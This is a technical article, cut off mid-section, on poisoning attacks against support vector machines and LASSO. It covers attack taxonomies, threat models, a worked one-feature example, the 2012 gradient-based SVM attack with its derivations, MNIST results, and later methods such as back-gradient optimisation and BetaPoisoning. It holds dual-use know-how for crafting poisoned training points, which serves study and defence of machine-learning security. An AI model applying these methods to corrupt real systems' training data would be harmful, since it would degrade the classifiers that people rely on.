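# Poisoning attacks on support vector machines and LASSO

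## What poisoning is and how it differs from evasion

A poisoning attack targets a machine-learning system through its training data, the examples from which the system learns. The attacker adds or alters examples so that the trained model makes mistakes. An evasion attack happens after training and does not change the model. The attacker disguises an input, such as a spam message or a malicious file, so that the model misclassifies it. Security researchers also call poisoning a causative attack and evasion an exploratory attack.

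Poisoning and evasion both exploit the assumption, made by most learning methods, that the data in training and the data in use follow the same distribution, a condition known as stationarity. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, 2022), a survey of more than 100 papers, describes poisoning as manipulation of the training data that compromises the model's performance at test time. In evasion, the attacker violates the assumption when the model is in use, by giving it inputs unlike those in the training data.

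An outsider's access to training data depends on where the data comes from. Xiao, Biggio and colleagues (2015), in *Is Feature Selection Secure against Training Data Poisoning?*, give the example of a spam filter that retrains on messages labelled by its users, so anyone with an account can add to its training data. Malware researchers collect samples with honeypots, which are deliberately vulnerable machines, so whoever attacks a honeypot supplies its data. Editing existing records is harder. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (2012) assumes that an attacker usually has no direct access to an existing training database but may be able to contribute new data. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, also let their attacker add points but not change existing ones, since changing them would require breaking into the system.

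The support vector machine (SVM) and LASSO, a form of linear regression, are convenient for studying poisoning. Security engineers use SVMs to detect malware, intrusions and spam, and methods like LASSO to select the informative features from the thousands a file or an email can yield. Both methods also have convex training problems, so any local optimum is a global one. An attacker who knows the data can therefore work out in advance how a change to it will affect the trained model.

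### Linear classifiers, SVMs and LASSO

A training set holds n examples. Each example has an input $x_i$ and a label $y_i$, which is −1 or +1. The input is a list of numbers called features, such as how often each word occurs in an email. A linear classifier uses weights w and an offset b to compute a score $f(x) = w \cdot x + b$. It predicts +1 when the score is zero or more and −1 otherwise. The inputs with a score of exactly zero form the decision boundary.

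Training an SVM means solving

$$\min_{w,b}\ \tfrac{1}{2}\|w\|^2 + C\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max(0,\ 1-y_i f(x_i)).$$

The quantity inside the sum is the hinge loss. It is zero for an example on the correct side of the boundary with a score of at least 1 in size, and it grows linearly as the example moves towards the wrong side and past it. The margin is the strip between the scores −1 and +1. Its width is $2/\|w\|$, so small weights give a wide margin. The constant C sets how heavily training penalises violations. A large C makes training accommodate nearly every example, while a small C allows some violations in return for a wider margin. Many papers write the same problem as an average loss plus a penalty of strength λ. Dividing the formula by Cn gives λ = 1/(Cn), so a large C means weak regularisation.

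Training points do not all affect an SVM equally. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2014), in *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments*, write the solution as $w=\sum_i \alpha_i y_i x_i$, where every coefficient $\alpha_i$ lies between 0 and C. An example on its correct side and beyond the margin has a coefficient of zero, and deleting it does not move the boundary. An example with a coefficient strictly between 0 and C sits exactly on the margin, and Biggio and colleagues call it a support vector. One that violates the margin has the full coefficient C, and they call it an error vector. (Textbooks often use "support vector" for every example with a non-zero coefficient.) An injected point therefore has no effect if the SVM classifies it correctly and beyond the margin, and no injected point can contribute more to w than C times its coordinates. SVMs can also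 learn curved boundaries by replacing the dot product between two inputs with a kernel function.

LASSO (the least absolute shrinkage and selection operator) predicts a number where an SVM predicts a class. Xiao and colleagues treat it together with two relatives, ridge regression and the elastic net, in a single formula:

$$\min_{w,b}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\tfrac{1}{2}\,(f(x_i)-y_i)^2+\lambda\,\Omega(w).$$

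The three methods differ only in the penalty Ω. LASSO uses the sum of the absolute weights, $\|w\|_1$, which drives many weights to exactly zero, and it selects the features whose weights remain non-zero. Ridge regression uses half the sum of the squared weights, $\tfrac12\|w\|_2^2$, which shrinks weights but usually doesn't eliminate them, so a designer who wants k features keeps the k with the largest weights. The elastic net mixes the two penalties in proportions ρ and 1 − ρ. LASSO's penalty is a convex substitute for the number of non-zero weights, which would be the ideal penalty but makes the problem NP-hard, meaning that no efficient general method for solving it is known.

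Any of these regressions becomes a classifier if one treats the labels −1 and +1 as numbers, fits the regression to them, and keeps only the sign of the output. However, squared loss penalizes a positive example with a score of 3 as much as one with a score of −1, because both miss the target of 1 by 2, even though the score of 3 gives the right answer. The hinge loss is 0 for the first and 2 for the second. With squared loss, points that an SVM would ignore therefore affect the fit.

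### One poisoned point, worked through

Take four examples with a single feature. The inputs −2 and −1 have the label −1, and the inputs 1 and 2 have the label +1. With no penalty (λ = 0), the least-squares line is f(x) = 0.6x. Its boundary is at 0, and it classifies all four inputs correctly.

An evader whose input is 1 and who wants the prediction −1 lowers the input to −0.1. The score becomes −0.06, so the prediction flips to −1. The model is unchanged, so the next person who submits a 1 still gets +1.

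A poisoner instead adds a fifth training example, the input 5 with the label −1. The new line crosses zero at 4, so the positive inputs 1 and 2 are both classified as −1, although the poisoner has not changed them. If the system rejects inputs above 3, the poisoner can add the point (3, −1) instead, but this moves the boundary only to about 1.56, and only the input 1 is misclassified.

| Training data | Fitted line | Boundary | Clean inputs the line gets wrong |
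|---|---|---|---|
| Four clean examples | 0.6x | 0 | none |
| Plus (3, −1) | 0.209x − 0.326 | 1.56 | 1 |
| Plus (5, −1) | 0.067x − 0.267 | 4 | 1 and 2 |
| Plus (5, +1) | 0.333x − 0.133 | 0.4 | none |

For a poisoned point (c, −1), the boundary lies at (5 + 3c)/(15 − 2c). The first error appears once c passes 2 and the second once it passes about 3.57. At c = 7.5 the line is flat and the model classifies every input as negative. Beyond that the line tilts the other way, and past c = 35 it misclassifies three of the four clean inputs. Capping the input can therefore help the defender a lot here if the cap is low enough. A limit of 2 would have stopped this attack, but a limit of 4 would not have.

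The last row of the table has an honest label, but it still moves the boundary because the squared loss penalises the original line for scoring that point at 3 instead of 1. An SVM with C = 1, trained on the four clean examples, has the score f(x) = x, and adding (5, +1) leaves that unchanged. Adding (3, −1) moves its boundary to 0.5, which causes no errors. Adding (5, −1) reduces the weight to zero, so every input scores −1 and both positives are misclassified, as they were with least squares. Four points on a line don't show how the two methods compare on real data, but they do show that the hinge loss alone does not protect against a point far enough out.

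### Availability, integrity and the names for attacks

The poisoner in this example damaged the classifier's legitimate function, meaning its accuracy on clean inputs, which nobody has tampered with. Accuracy fell from four out of four to two out of four. Poisoning that aims to raise the overall error on clean inputs is an indiscriminate availability attack. Researchers often compare it to a denial of service, in which someone typically floods a server until legitimate users cannot get through. A poisoned classifier keeps running, but people can no longer rely on its answers and may well switch it off.

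In *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006) asked whether an adversary could degrade an intrusion detector until its administrators were forced to disable it. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Huang, Joseph and colleagues (2011) explain that a spammer could benefit from making a filter discard real mail, because the user is likely to turn the filter off and then see the spammer's advertisements. A dishonest merchant might also want a competitor's filter to discard orders from customers.

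The 2006 paper introduced the scheme that most later work follows, which describes an attack by its influence, security violation and specificity. Influence is causative if the attacker has some control over the training data and exploratory if not. Exploratory attacks include evasion, but also probing a classifier to find out what it has learned. The security violation is one of integrity if hostile inputs pass as normal, and one of availability if false positives and false negatives become so common that the system is unusable. Specificity ranges from targeted, where the attacker cares about one input or a small set, to indiscriminate, where any input from a broad class will do.

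*The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) treats the three axes as independent, which yields eight classes of attack, and illustrates them with a spam filter. In a causative integrity attack, a spammer sends harmless messages built from the same words as a future campaign, so that the filter learns to let the campaign through. For example, the pitch "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" can be rearranged into "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?", which looks identical to a filter that checks only which words appear. In a causative availability attack, the spammer mixes ordinary vocabulary into obvious spam, so that retraining teaches the filter to block ordinary mail. Changing the wording of a spam message to get it past a finished filter is an exploratory integrity attack. Exploratory availability attacks are rarer. In the paper's example,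 a spammer forges the victim's address as the sender, so that bounces and angry replies flood the victim's inbox.

In 2006, "availability" attacks covered both false positives and false negatives, but in 2010 Barreno and colleagues tied the term mainly to false positives, the benign inputs that a filter blocks. The literature on SVMs and LASSO mostly follows the broader sense. Xiao and colleagues, for example, define an availability attack on a classifier as one that causes the largest possible classification error. In the worked example, the point (5, −1) makes the filter block two good messages if +1 stands for legitimate mail, but lets two malicious files through if +1 stands for malware, which is an integrity violation under the 2010 definitions. An attack that maximises error does not distinguish between these cases, and a single accuracy figure does not show which of them has occurred.

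Many later papers include privacy as a third kind of violation. Huang and colleagues added it in 2011, noting that the original taxonomy had not covered attacks that extract confidential information from a learner.

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), report AI 100-2 of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), sets out a standard vocabulary. It lists three attacker goals: availability breakdown, integrity violation and privacy compromise. It defines poisoning as an attack during training, which includes both data poisoning, where the adversary inserts or modifies training samples, and model poisoning, where the adversary controls the model's parameters directly. The attacks on SVMs and LASSO are data poisoning. The report defines evasion as modifying a test sample at deployment to change the model's prediction.

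NIST's scheme also ties an attack's specificity to the type of violation. Availability poisoning degrades a model indiscriminately, while targeted poisoning changes the prediction on a small number of samples and counts as an integrity violation. Barreno and colleagues' scheme allows for a targeted availability attack, such as one that blocks a single message from a competitor. Under NIST's definitions, the same attack would be targeted poisoning and therefore an integrity violation. The two sources also classify Kearns and Li's work differently. Vassilev and colleagues list work by the pair from 1988 as an early instance of evasion, whereas Barreno and colleagues describe Kearns and Li's result as a bound on learning from maliciously corrupted training examples, which is poisoning. Barreno and colleagues' description includes the bound itself and looks correct.

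An attacker can also combine poisoning with evasion. Xiao and colleagues imagine a spammer who poisons the training data so that feature selection leaves out the words her spam relies on, or favours features she can easily change later. The filter still handles ordinary mail but becomes easier to evade. Barreno and colleagues describe a "red herring" attack on a virus detector, in which the attacker plants a spurious feature in every malicious sample the defender trains on, so that the detector relies on it, and then leaves it out of the real attack. Huang and colleagues poisoned a network anomaly detector by adding extra traffic along one route. The added variance made a later flood of traffic there look normal. All of these are causative integrity attacks, and a test of overall accuracy on clean inputs could miss them.

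### What the attacker knows and can do

A claim that a poisoning attack works means little without a threat model, which states the attacker's goal, knowledge and capability. Biggio and colleagues ask for all three before any experiment begins. The goal must be something one can calculate, such as the average loss on clean data. The attacker's knowledge may include the training set, the features, the learning algorithm, its learned parameters, and any feedback the system gives on test queries.

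An attacker with perfect knowledge knows everything about the target system. In the limited-knowledge setting that Xiao and colleagues use for poisoning, she knows the features and the algorithm but not the training set. She collects surrogate data from the same kind of source, trains a model on it, designs her poison against that model, and injects the poison into the real system. In NIST's terms, the perfect-knowledge attack is white-box, and the surrogate attack is one of several grey-box settings between white-box and black-box, where the attacker knows next to nothing.

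Researchers defend the assumption that an attacker has perfect knowledge, even though it sounds far-fetched for a spammer, by citing the old cryptographic principle that a system's safety should not depend on secrecy. Steinhardt and colleagues add that a determined attacker can often reconstruct the details. Perfect-knowledge experiments, though often said to reveal the worst case, do so only if the attacker finds the best possible poison, and researchers can report only the best poison their search found. A successful attack therefore proves that at least this much damage is possible, but showing that no attack could do more takes a different kind of argument.

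Capability covers the practical limits on the attacker, including whether she can choose the labels of the points she injects, which features she can alter, and by how much. If antivirus software assigns the labels, she has to build a file that the software will label as she wants, a restriction NIST calls a label limit. The inputs and labels that remain open to her make up the feasible set, which the cap at 3 shrank in the worked example. Some limits come from the data format, since a word count cannot be negative. Others come from data sanitisation, in which a defender discards suspicious points before training. An evader faces a different constraint, because a malicious file must still do its damage after it is disguised.

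The attacker's budget is the number of points she may inject, and papers report it in two ways. Steinhardt and colleagues add up to εn poisoned points to n clean ones, so ε is the ratio of poisoned to clean points. Huang and colleagues plot the damage to a spam filter against the poisoned share of the whole training set. A ratio r corresponds to a share of r/(1 + r). The difference is negligible for small budgets, since a ratio of 3% is a share of 2.9%, but a ratio of 30% is a share of only 23%, and a ratio of 100% is a share of 50%. The single poisoned point in the worked example is a ratio of 25% and a share of 20%, which is a large budget for any attacker.

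### One search inside another

The difference between evasion and poisoning is sharpest when one writes both as optimisation problems. Let +1 be the malicious class. An evader who starts from the input x solves

$$\min_{x'}\ f(x')\quad\text{subject to}\quad d(x',x)\le d_{\max},$$

where d measures how far the disguised input x′ has moved from the original. The function f is fixed. Biggio and colleagues have the attacker push the score as low as she can instead of stopping just below zero, because a defender could defeat a narrow escape by shifting the threshold a little.

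A poisoner cannot treat f as fixed, since changing f is the purpose of the attack. For a single poisoned input $x_c$ with the label $y_c$, the formulation of Xiao and colleagues is

$$\max_{x_c}\ \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\ell(\hat y_j, f(\hat x_j))+\lambda\,\Omega(w),\qquad (w,b)\ \text{solving the training problem on}\ \hat D\cup\{(x_c,y_c)\}.$$

Here $\hat D$ is the attacker's copy of the data, or her surrogate for it, with m examples $(\hat x_j, \hat y_j)$, and ℓ is the loss. The sum excludes the poisoned point because the attacker wants errors on clean data and gains nothing from errors on her own point. The learner trains on that point, which affects the sum only by changing w and b. This is a bilevel problem, meaning that one optimisation, the attacker's search over poisoned data, contains another, the learner's training. Vassilev and colleagues describe optimisation-based attacks on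 SVMs and linear regression in the same way, with the attacker maximising the hinge loss for SVMs and the mean squared error for regression.

Attackers want to cause errors, but they maximise the loss because the error count changes only in jumps. In the worked example, the count stays at zero until c passes 2, then jumps to one and stays there until about 3.57. Between jumps, a small change in c doesn't affect the count, but it does change the loss, and the slope of the loss gives the direction in which to move c. However, an attack may raise the loss a great deal while flipping few predictions.

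Bilevel problems are generally hard to solve. Each candidate for $x_c$ defines a new training problem. Even when that inner problem is convex, the attacker's objective usually is not convex in $x_c$, so a search can stop at a point that is only locally optimal. Optimizing several poisoned points is harder still, because the effect of each depends on the others. In their SVM experiments, Biggio and colleagues add one point at a time and compute each new point against data that includes the earlier poisoned points.

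The least-squares example avoided these difficulties because its inner problem has an exact formula for its solution, which gave the expression (5 + 3c)/(15 − 2c). SVMs and LASSO generally have no such formula, but their trained weights must satisfy a set of equations and inequalities called the optimality (KKT) conditions. An attacker can use these conditions to calculate how the weights respond to a small movement of the poisoned point without retraining from scratch. The SVM attack of 2012 and the LASSO attack of 2015 both rely on that calculation.

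## Attacks that optimise a training point against an SVM

Battista Biggio, Blaine Nelson and Pavel Laskov were the first to show that poisoning works against SVMs, in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*. Their attack adds a single point to the training set. The attacker knows the training set, the features and the algorithm. She chooses the point's label, then optimises its position $x_c$ to make the retrained SVM perform as badly as possible on clean data.

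The label $y_c$ stays fixed during the search. The class it names is called the attacking class, and the other is called the attacked class. If a classifier separates 7s from 1s and the attacker adds a point falsely labelled 1, then 1 is the attacking class and 7 is the attacked class.

1. Train an SVM on the clean training data.
2. Copy a point of the attacked class and flip its label. The copy is the first version of the attack point.
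3. Retrain the SVM with the attack point included.
4. On a separate validation set of clean examples, work out the direction in which moving the attack point would raise the hinge loss fastest.
5. Move the attack point a short, fixed distance t in that direction, keeping it inside the feasible set.
6. Go back to step 3, and stop when a move raises the loss by less than a small threshold.

The attacker measures the loss on a validation set because she wants to cause errors on future inputs, and the training data are only a sample of those. Step 3 takes less computation than solving the whole SVM problem again, because only one training point has moved and she can use an incremental algorithm to update the existing solution.

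### How the trained SVM responds to a small move

Step 4 is the hard one because a handwritten digit has 784 pixels, and the attack can change any of them. Retraining the SVM once per pixel at every iteration would be very slow. The optimality conditions give all 784 slopes from one calculation.

Let $K(x_i,x_j)$ be the kernel value of two inputs, which for a linear SVM is their dot product, and let $Q_{ij}=y_iy_jK(x_i,x_j)$. For each training point define

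$$g_i=\sum_j Q_{ij}\alpha_j+y_ib-1,$$

which equals $y_if(x_i)-1$. It is positive when the point is on its correct side and beyond the margin. The trained SVM satisfies

$$g_i\ \begin{cases}>0 & \text{for reserve points, with } \alpha_i=0\\ =0 & \text{for margin points, with } 0<\alpha_i<C\\ <0 & \text{for error points, with } \alpha_i=C\end{cases}\qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum_j y_j\alpha_j=0.$$

Suppose the attack point is an error point, so that $\alpha_c=C$, and shift it very slightly. As long as no training point changes set, the reserve points keep a coefficient of 0 and the error points keep C. Only the coefficients of the margin points and the offset b can adjust, and they have to adjust in such a way that every margin point stays exactly on the margin and the weighted sum of labels stays at zero. Writing s for the margin points and differentiating both conditions gives

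$$Q_{ss}\frac{\partial\alpha_s}{\partial x_c}+y_s\frac{\partial b}{\partial x_c}=-\alpha_c\frac{\partial Q_{sc}}{\partial x_c},\qquad y_s^\top\frac{\partial\alpha_s}{\partial x_c}=0.$$

For each feature this is a linear system with one unknown per margin point and one more for the offset. Let v be the vector that satisfies $Q_{ss}v=y_s$, and let ζ be the dot product $v\cdot y_s$. The solution is then

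$$\frac{\partial b}{\partial x_c}=-\frac{\alpha_c}{\zeta}\,v^\top\frac{\partial Q_{sc}}{\partial x_c},\qquad \frac{\partial\alpha_s}{\partial x_c}=-\frac{\alpha_c}{\zeta}\left(\zeta Q_{ss}^{-1}-vv^\top\right)\frac{\partial Q_{sc}}{\partial x_c}.$$

The attacker's objective L is the sum of $\max(0,-g_k)$ over the validation points k. Points with zero loss drop out, and this also avoids the kink in the hinge loss. For the rest, the position of the attack point enters $g_k$ through the margin coefficients, through the offset, and directly through the kernel value between k and the attack point. Substituting the two responses gives

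$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_c}=-\alpha_c\sum_{k:\,g_k<0}\left(M_k\frac{\partial Q_{sc}}{\partial x_c}+\frac{\partial Q_{kc}}{\partial x_c}\right),\qquad M_k=-\frac1\zeta\left(Q_{ks}(\zeta Q_{ss}^{-1}-vv^\top)+y_kv^\top\right).$$

The formula printed in 2012 lacks a leading minus sign, which is needed because $L$ sums $-g_k$. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018) gives a simplified version with the correct sign. The loss did rise in the 2012 experiments, so the error is probably only in the printing. The gradient is approximate when an attack point lies on the margin, because the point's own condition $g_c=0$ involves the products of $x_c$ with all the other training points, and the published derivation omits those terms.

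The starting position matters because the gradient is multiplied by $\alpha_c$. If the attack point moves beyond the margin on the side that matches its false label, it becomes a reserve point, and both $\alpha_c$ and the gradient drop to zero. Starting from a copy of a point deep inside the other class avoids this initially.

### Why the steps have to be small

This holds only while the three sets keep their members. When the coefficient of a margin point reaches C, or an error point moves back onto the margin, a different linear system applies. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov had no easy way to compute how far the attack point could move before that happened. Gradient methods usually handle this with a line search, which tries several step lengths and keeps the best. They thought this would be too slow, because each long step would require a lot of computation to retrain the SVM, so they used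 many tiny steps of constant length.

The four-point example from the previous section shows a change of set. The clean inputs are −2 and −1 with the label −1, and 1 and 2 with the label +1, and C is 1. The attack point is a copy of the input 2 with its label flipped, (2, −1). After retraining, the clean inputs −1 and 2 sit on the margin, the score is f(x) = (2x − 1)/3, and the boundary lies at 0.5. By the linear system, each unit the attack point moves to the right raises the coefficients of both margin points by 1/3 and leaves b unchanged. The higher coefficients add 2/3 + 1/3 = 1 to the weight w, but the attack point's own term subtracts 1, so the boundary stays at 0.5.

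This continues until the attack point reaches 10/3, where both margin coefficients hit the cap of 1. From there the weight falls as 4 − c, where c is the position of the attack point. At c = 4 the weight is zero, every input scores −1, and the classifier gets both positive examples wrong. A search by tiny steps would never have found this, because the gradient at its starting position is exactly zero. The example is extreme in that it has only one feature, so two margin points determine the whole line. With d features it generally takes d + 1 margin points, so 100 images with 784 pixels each cannot determine the boundary completely.

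### Other kernels

The gradient depends on the attack point's position only through derivatives of kernel values, so the same method works for curved decision boundaries if it uses the derivative of the relevant kernel.

| Kernel | $K(x_i,x_c)$ | Derivative with respect to $x_c$ |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | $x_i\cdot x_c$ | $x_i$ |
| Polynomial of degree p | $(x_i\cdot x_c+R)^p$ | $p\,(x_i\cdot x_c+R)^{p-1}x_i$ |
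| RBF | $e^{-\gamma\|x_i-x_c\|^2}$ | $2\gamma K(x_i,x_c)(x_i-x_c)$ |

The RBF (radial basis function) kernel measures similarity, with a value of 1 for identical inputs and near 0 for distant ones. A kernel corresponds to a dot product in another, often much larger, feature space. Earlier attacks on kernel methods constructed their points in that larger space, where an attacker has no practical way to place them. With the derivatives in the table, she can move the actual input. For the two nonlinear kernels, the derivative depends on the attack point's current position, which the attack approximates with the previous one. This is accurate enough when steps are small.

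The kernel also affects how far the attack point moves. An RBF kernel value never exceeds 1, so the attack point's own term can shift the score of any input by at most C, and it hardly affects inputs far from the point. With a linear kernel, the point's effect on a score grows as it moves away from the origin. The search then has no natural place to stop, so the point had to be confined to a box.

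### Why one point can do so much

The attack point contributes the term $\alpha_cy_cx_c$ to the sum that forms the weights of a linear SVM. Training keeps the coefficient $\alpha_c$ at or below C but does not limit the length of $x_c$, so a point ten times as long as an ordinary example can contribute up to ten times as much to the weights. Only the input format or a filter can limit that length. In the digit images, every pixel lies between 0 and 1, so no image can have a length above √784 = 28.

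Two features of the SVM add to the effect. First, the hinge loss has the same slope however wrong a point is, so a badly misplaced point keeps the full coefficient C, even though a person looking at the data might have thrown it out. Biggio and colleagues suggested in 2014 that a loss that levels off, such as the ramp loss, would limit the influence of any single point, but would make the training problem non-convex. Second, the coefficients must satisfy $\sum_jy_j\alpha_j=0$. An attack point with the coefficient C adds weight to one class, so the coefficients of clean points have to shift by a total of C to restore the balance.

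Moving the attack point farther away does not increase the damage without limit, though. In the four-point example, the SVM scores every input at −1 from c = 4 onwards, so the attack point then lies exactly on the margin. Beyond c = 5, its coefficient must fall below the cap of 1. The coefficient can be at most 6/(c + 1), so the attack point's pull, the coefficient times c, never reaches 6. A similar limit applies in general. Setting w = 0 and b = 0 gives an objective value of C(n + 1) on the n + 1 training points, so the solution must satisfy $\tfrac12\|w\|^2\le C(n+1)$, which limits the size of the weight vector however far away the attack point is. A distant point can still shrink the weight vector or turn it in the wrong direction.

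### Two Gaussian clouds

The first experiment used artificial data with only two features, so that the search could be compared with a complete map of the attack point's effect. Each class was a Gaussian cloud with a variance of 0.6 in each direction, with the negative class centred at (−1.5, 0) and the positive class at (1.5, 0). The training set held 25 points per class, the validation set held 500 per class, and the SVM used C = 1. The attack point started as a positive example with its label flipped to negative. The map was made by training an SVM with the attack point at positions throughout the square from −5 to 5 in both features, and recording the hinge loss and error rate on the validation set.

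With the linear kernel, the attack point ended at a corner of its allowed box, which ran from −4 to 4 in both directions. With an RBF kernel (γ = 0.5), it ended at a peak of the loss, where the error rate was also the highest on the map. The maps of loss and error had similar shapes, which supports using the hinge loss as a stand-in for the number of mistakes. This is good evidence that the search works in two dimensions. Such maps can't be drawn for images with 784 pixels, so the quality of the search on real images has to be inferred from the damage the attack does.

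### Three pairs of digits

The experiments on real data used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits stored as greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels. Linear SVMs with C = 1 were trained to separate 7 from 1, 9 from 8, and 4 from 0. Each training set had 100 randomly drawn images and each validation set had 500. The final error was measured on MNIST's own test images.

In the runs selected for display, one attack point raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%. In the poisoned images, the foot of the 7 straightened to resemble a 1, the lower part of the 9 grew rounder like an 8, and a ring of noise appeared around the 4, making it look more like a 0. Each attack point carried the label of the digit it was coming to resemble, so the search had blended the two classes into one confusing image.

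The same runs contain a comparison with a plain label flip. The attack point starts as a genuine image with the wrong label, so the error before its first move is the error after one random flip. The error at the end was much higher, and the whole difference comes from changing the pixels. However, this comparison rests on a few displayed runs. The averaged experiment plots the error only under the optimised attack, with no curve for random flips.

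Biggio and colleagues reported in 2014 that, for the single-point result, they had run each attack five times from different starting images and kept the best. In the averaged experiment, which added several points one after another without restarts, the attacker's points had to make up at least 4–6% of the training data to reach the same error of 15–20%. With 100 clean images, that is roughly four to six added points, compared with one in the best run. An attacker with full knowledge can restart the search as often as she likes on her own computer, so the best of five is a fair measure of what a patient attacker could achieve, but a typical run needs about five times as many points.

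The averaged error rose steadily with the share of poisoned points but varied widely between runs. The authors attributed this variation to the small training and validation sets. Small training sets probably also make the attack look stronger than it would be on larger ones, since one point added to 100 images is already about 1% of the data and has few clean neighbours to outweigh it. Steinhardt and colleagues later found only small damage on the full MNIST set of 1s and 7s.

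### From feature vectors to real attacks

The digit experiments test the worst case, in which the attacker has full knowledge. They show that one poisoned training point can reduce the accuracy of an SVM trained on 100 digits by this much, but they don't measure how often a less informed attacker would succeed. Biggio and colleagues thought an attacker could realistically use surrogate data, since someone attacking an intrusion detector can record network traffic herself, but they left testing such an attack to future work.

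The attacker also chooses her point's label, which she could not do if a spam filter's users assigned the labels. To poison such a filter as the digit attack does, she would need a message whose features place it well inside one class but which users would label as the other. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov acknowledged this limitation but did not add this constraint to the search.

Even with the right label, the attacker still has to turn the list of numbers the search returns into a real object. This is trivial for an image of a digit, because the numbers are the pixels. For an email, the numbers may be word counts after several rounds of normalisation, and there may be no message that produces the optimal list. The problem is milder for malicious PDF files. Biggio and colleagues describe a detector that counts keywords in the file's structure. An attacker can easily add objects to a PDF, which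 raises the counts, but removing an embedded object may corrupt the file. She can include such constraints in the feasible set.

### Faster gradients

Later researchers kept the bilevel problem but solved it differently. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* replaced the constant step with a line search of up to 20 trials, so that the attack point could take larger steps where the loss allowed it, and the optimisation typically finished after about a hundred steps. The 2012 paper placed attack points one by one and left open how to optimise several at once. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (2026) still states the attack as a bilevel problem and allows the attacker to optimise the points singly, in small batches or all together.

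A bigger change concerned the cost of the gradient. For a learner with a smooth training objective $\mathcal L$ and weights w, the counterpart of the SVM formula is

$$\nabla_{x_c}L=-(\nabla_{x_c}\nabla_w\mathcal L)\,(\nabla_w^2\mathcal L)^{-1}\,\nabla_wL.$$

The matrix in the middle has a row and a column for every parameter. With p parameters, storing it takes memory proportional to p² and inverting it takes time proportional to p³. For a small neural network with 450,000 parameters, it would have about 200 billion entries. The SVM attack avoids this problem because its linear system has only one row per margin point, plus one. An attacker can avoid forming the matrix explicitly, but must still solve the training problem almost exactly at every step, because the formula is valid only at the optimum.

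*Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* (Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues, 2017) dropped that requirement. Its method treats training as a fixed number T of gradient-descent steps. The attacker can then differentiate the final weights with respect to $x_c$ by working backwards through the steps, collecting the effect of a small change in $x_c$ at each one. Storing every intermediate set of weights would take too much memory, so the method recovers them during the backward pass by reversing the updates. The computation grows in proportion to T, which can be modest. The experiments used 100 steps for logistic regression and 200 for a small neural network.

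Muñoz-González and colleagues tested the attack on a collection of spam emails, using training sets of 100 messages. Two linear classifiers reached error rates of up to 30% when the attacker controlled 15% of the training data, and a network with one hidden layer reached 25%. Poisoned data designed against one of the linear classifiers did about as much damage to the other, so the attack still works if the attacker guesses the wrong linear method. When they added 10 poisoned images to 1,000 clean ones, the error of a larger network for recognising digits barely rose. Under the same conditions, the error of logistic regression rose from 2% to 4.3%, compared with 2.1% when labels were flipped at random.

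### Whether the attacker needs the bilevel problem at all

In *The Hammer and the Nut*, Cinà, Biggio and colleagues (2021) asked whether poisoning linear classifiers requires bilevel optimisation. Their alternative, BetaPoisoning, does not train the target model or need its training set. The attacker samples data from the same source, estimates where the examples of one class are densest, and places a point there with the other class's label. To speed up the search, she builds the point as a weighted mixture of a few real examples and adjusts only the weights. For MNIST, adjusting 15 weights was enough, instead of 784 pixels.

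In the paper's two-dimensional illustration, BetaPoisoning aims for the middle of a class, while the bilevel optimum lies far out in a corner, as it did for the linear SVM in 2012. The paper also compares BetaPoisoning with the 2012 attack, using linear SVMs that separate the digits 4 from 0 and 9 from 8, with 400 training images per pair and five repetitions. The two attacks lowered accuracy by similar amounts, and BetaPoisoning did better in some cases where regularisation was weak. BetaPoisoning took about 11 seconds to produce 100 poisoned points (25% of the clean training set, or 20% of the combined set), while the 2012 attack took between 123 and 168 seconds. On colour photographs, BetaPoisoning took under 10 seconds, compared with between 1.8 and 4.9 hours for a bilevel attack on logistic regression.

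*Defending Against Beta Poisoning Attacks in Machine Learning Models* (2025) says that heuristics of this kind have become appealing because bilevel optimisation takes so much computation. When assessing the risk, it matters at least as much as the time saved that the attacker needs to know less. BetaPoisoning did its damage without the target's training data, so these classifiers are vulnerable even to attackers without the full knowledge assumed in the 2012 results.

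The comparison also casts some doubt on the bilevel searches. If a point far from the supposed optimum does as much harm, either many positions are about equally harmful or the gradient search often stops well short of the best one. Cinà and colleagues describe their bilevel competitors as exact solutions, but the 2012 attack finds a local maximum, which may not be the most harmful point.

The closest available check on whether local search finds the best attack is for logistic regression. *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression* (Costa, Pinheiro and Schmidt, 2026) tested attacks on eight datasets, with poisoning ratios from 5% to 20%. A local search from five random starts took less than a second on seven of the datasets and cut accuracy by up to 29 percentage points. The paper also applied a global solver to the same problem. The solver searches for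 the best attack while computing an upper bound on the loss any attack can cause. An attack is provably optimal if its loss reaches that bound, but none did in 128 runs of an hour each. With the paper's improved formulation, the bound was 4% to 78% above the loss from the best attack found, depending on the dataset and the poisoning budget.

An attack can raise the loss without causing many more mistakes. When Costa and colleagues increased the poisoning ratio on the spam data from 5% to 20%, the average training loss under attack rose from about 908 to 998. Accuracy on the test emails had already fallen by 26 percentage points at 5%, and it fell by less than one more point.

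## Attacks that control which features LASSO selects

An attacker who poisons LASSO can target its error rate, as with an SVM, or the list of features it selects. Analysts often treat that list as a finding in its own right, for instance about which genes are associated with a disease. Engineers may also train a second classifier on only the selected features.

### The threshold a feature has to cross

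The residual of an example is the part of its label that the fitted model f fails to explain, $y_i-f(x_i)$. For each feature k, let

$$q_k=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n x_{ik}\,(y_i-f(x_i))$$

be the average product of the feature and the residual. It measures how strongly the feature still goes with the label after the model has accounted for the selected features. Raising the weight $w_k$ slightly above zero lowers the average loss at the rate $q_k$ and raises the penalty at the rate λ, so this is worthwhile only if $q_k$ exceeds λ. The optimality conditions state the same thing for weights of either sign:

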